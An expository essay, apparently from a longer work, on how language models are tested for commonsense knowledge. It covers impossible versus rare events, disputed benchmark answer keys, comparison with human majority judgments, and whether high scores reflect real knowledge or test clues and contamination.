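Many tests require a program to choose the most likely of several continuations. A program can do well on them by preferring whatever is typical, without distinguishing rare events from impossible ones. The psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson illustrated the difference with a story about Marissa, who forgets to bring her pillow on a camping trip and instead fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Clothes are the obvious choice, but people judge leaves much more sensible than water, though few have ever made a pillow out of leaves.

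Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether language models make this distinction, using 154 English sentence pairs from an experiment with human readers and 57 Mandarin pairs from another. The two sentences in a pair differ in one word. For example, a doctor, a patient or a guest discovers the cure for a disease in a possible sentence, and a medication or a stamp discovers it in an impossible one. Of the possible discoverers, only the doctor is typical. "Doctor", "patient" and "medication" are related in meaning to the rest of the sentence, but "guest" and "stamp" are not.

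A model passed an item if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows the range of English scores across the 40 models listed in the study.

| Possible discoverer | Impossible discoverer | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Stamp | 95.5% to 100% |
| Doctor | Medication | 85.8% to 98.1% |
| Patient | Stamp | 87.1% to 98.7% |
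| Patient | Medication | 69.0% to 79.4% |
| Guest | Stamp | 68.4% to 84.5% |
| Guest | Medication | 16.8% to 42.6% |

In the last row, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time. The 25 models tested in Mandarin did no better than 50 per cent on the equivalent comparison. Michaelov and colleagues concluded that models rely partly on how typical an event is and on how closely its words are related, and that earlier studies had overestimated models' knowledge of events.

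The researchers tested ten versions of a model called Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at 20 points in their training. Scores on guest against medication never rose above chance, and the larger models if anything got worse. Scores on the other comparisons generally rose with training.

The researchers tested Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral NeMo, Qwen 2.5 and other models of that generation. None had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026. All were base models, which are trained only to predict text. The researchers wanted to know whether models use knowledge of the world when they predict words, not whether they can answer questions about it.

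This makes the comparison with people uneven. The readers who judged the English sentences rated the impossible ones as much less plausible, but they were giving considered judgments of whole sentences. Human readers' fast predictions also lean towards related words. In one story, someone waiting to see an art exhibition finally gets in after standing in a long *line*. Neither "painting" nor "toothbrush" could replace "line", but measurements taken during reading suggest that people anticipate "painting" more strongly. Michaelov had earlier found the same pattern in language models. Low scores in the last row may therefore show that models predict words somewhat as people do, although people go on to reject the impossible sentence.

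*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found evidence that a language model can hold information about what is possible that its predictions don't reflect. It examined the internal activity of models as they processed descriptions of events, and found patterns that separate categories such as improbable, impossible and inconceivable. These patterns distinguished the categories better than the probabilities the models gave to the sentences, and they also matched how people sort such events.

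### Who decides the right answer

The tests so far score a program's answers against a key, on the assumption that everyone would give the same answer. This is nearly true for the trophy and the suitcase, but it is a less safe assumption for other tests. An item in HellaSwag, a widely used set, describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The correct continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, because that is what happened in the source video. Getting into a bath tub with the dog counts as wrong, though some dog owners have done it. In the question about where adults use glue sticks, "classroom" also counts as wrong, though teachers use them there.

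Nguyen and colleagues mention audits of commonsense tests in which independent people often disagreed about the answers and relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the original answer key. A model with a very high score on such a test answers like the people who wrote it, but may not answer like other people.

The researchers therefore scored 35 models against the Americans who had rated claims in the survey by Whiting and Watts. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude 3, as well as many whose weights anyone can download. For every claim, each model answered the same two questions as the survey participants. Its consensus score was the share of claims on which it agreed with the human majority, and its awareness score was the share on which it correctly predicted the majority's view. The researchers combined the two scores with the survey's formula and scored people the same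 way. They compared a model with each person only on the 50 claims that person had rated.

The best model, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3 per cent, better than 64.5 per cent of the people tested. But 25 of the 35 models fell below the median person, and Claude 3 Opus did better than only about a third of people. Within the same family, larger models generally did better, by about 8.6 points for a tenfold increase in size. Models that users preferred in conversation did not reliably score higher.

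These placements are a poor guide to whether a model could follow a story. Claude 3 Opus lost a point by disagreeing that 80 per cent of success is showing up, though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. A reader who rejects that proverb can still understand a person who believes it. Nearly all the models also scored higher on claims that were factual or about the physical world, which are closer to what scripts and frames contain. People had a slight advantage because their own ratings helped determine the majority, although a formula that allowed for this gave similar results.

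Nguyen and colleagues also used each model to simulate a population. If a model assigned a probability of 0.7 to "yes" for a claim, they treated this as 70 per cent of an imaginary public agreeing. They then gave each claim a commonsensicality score in that public and compared it with the score from real people. The best correlations were between 0.41 and 0.43, against 0.60 between random halves of the human sample. The shortfall is larger than these figures suggest, because each half had few raters per claim. A model that reproduced the population's views exactly should correlate with the full sample at well above 0.60.

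The correlation was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for the later GPT-4o. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that training models to be helpful pushes their answers towards near-certain "yes" or "no". Such a model may be able to predict that people disagree about a proverb, but its own answer will hardly vary. The measure compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of answers across people, so one person asked the same question a hundred times would also fail it.

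### Knowledge or traces

Models may score well on questions about unstated knowledge because they learned that knowledge from text, even though reporting bias makes ordinary facts less common in writing than in life. Or the test items may contain clues, such as word associations, that lead to the right answer without it. If a model trained only on text has learned the knowledge, then text as a whole must contain it in some form, which would count against the strongest version of the claim that commonsense knowledge goes unstated.

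Annotators found that 37 of the 273 original sentences could be answered by simple associations. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. "It" is easily matched to the roof because people repair roofs more often than trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57 per cent, while the best models reached 90 per cent.

Models might also have seen the answers. The original schemas have been on the web since 2011, in the kind of text developers use to train models. One set avoids this problem because its 145 test sentences came from previously unreleased schemas. The RoBERTa model that scored 90.1 per cent on the published sentences scored 85.6 per cent on these. Memorised answers can therefore account for only a small part of its success.

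In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued that lenient marking, leftover clues and leaked knowledge had all inflated the scores. When they corrected for these, performance dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues point out, though, that this work concerned models specially trained on pronoun problems. A model can learn the quirks of a test from such training. GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent without special training, so quirks are a less likely explanation for its score.

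A model's score also depends on how it is prompted. Bian and colleagues found that ChatGPT got 73.3 per cent of Winograd schemas right when it answered directly, 80.7 per cent when it first wrote some general rules, and 82.1 per cent when it first wrote short stories about similar situations. The model wrote the rules and stories itself, so it was given no new facts. A program that relied only on clues in the wording should gain little from this step. The gain therefore suggests that ChatGPT had relevant knowledge and did not always use it, as happened with people who heard the laundry passage without its title.

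Bian and colleagues also measured how predictable each model's stories and rules were to that model, compared with the same words in random order. Stories were more predictable than rules for both models tested this way. We would expect this if people seldom write "adults use glue sticks in offices" but often describe someone using one there. A model could learn the fact from many such descriptions, as a child might learn it from watching.

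The study of impossible events is the best evidence for traces of this knowledge in models, because its sentences deliberately make relatedness and possibility conflict. In an ordinary test the two usually favor the same answer, so a high score can't show which one a model used. Michaelov and colleagues showed that relatedness strongly influences the predictions of smaller base models. They did not show that these models lack the knowledge, and the internal patterns reported in *Is This Just Fantasy?* suggest that models often have it.

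On balance, traces alone can't explain why the scores are so high and hold up so well on unpublished items. Clues and special training probably inflated some of the early results. The models' success is therefore good evidence against Saba's claim that what speakers leave out can't be learned from what they say. It is much weaker evidence that models use the knowledge as people do, or that any one model has all of it.

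A fair test of the first explanation would use different tasks that require the same piece of knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the fact behind the trophy sentence also applies to milk in a bottle, a picture on a page and a robot loading a box. A program that has learned this fact should handle all of these cases, while one that has learned a pattern about pronouns should fail on the bottle. Kocijan and colleagues also recommend testing programs with long documents and open questions that have no fixed list of answers, even though the answers are harder to mark. Lehnert's program also answered open questions, but only about stories its builders knew it could read.
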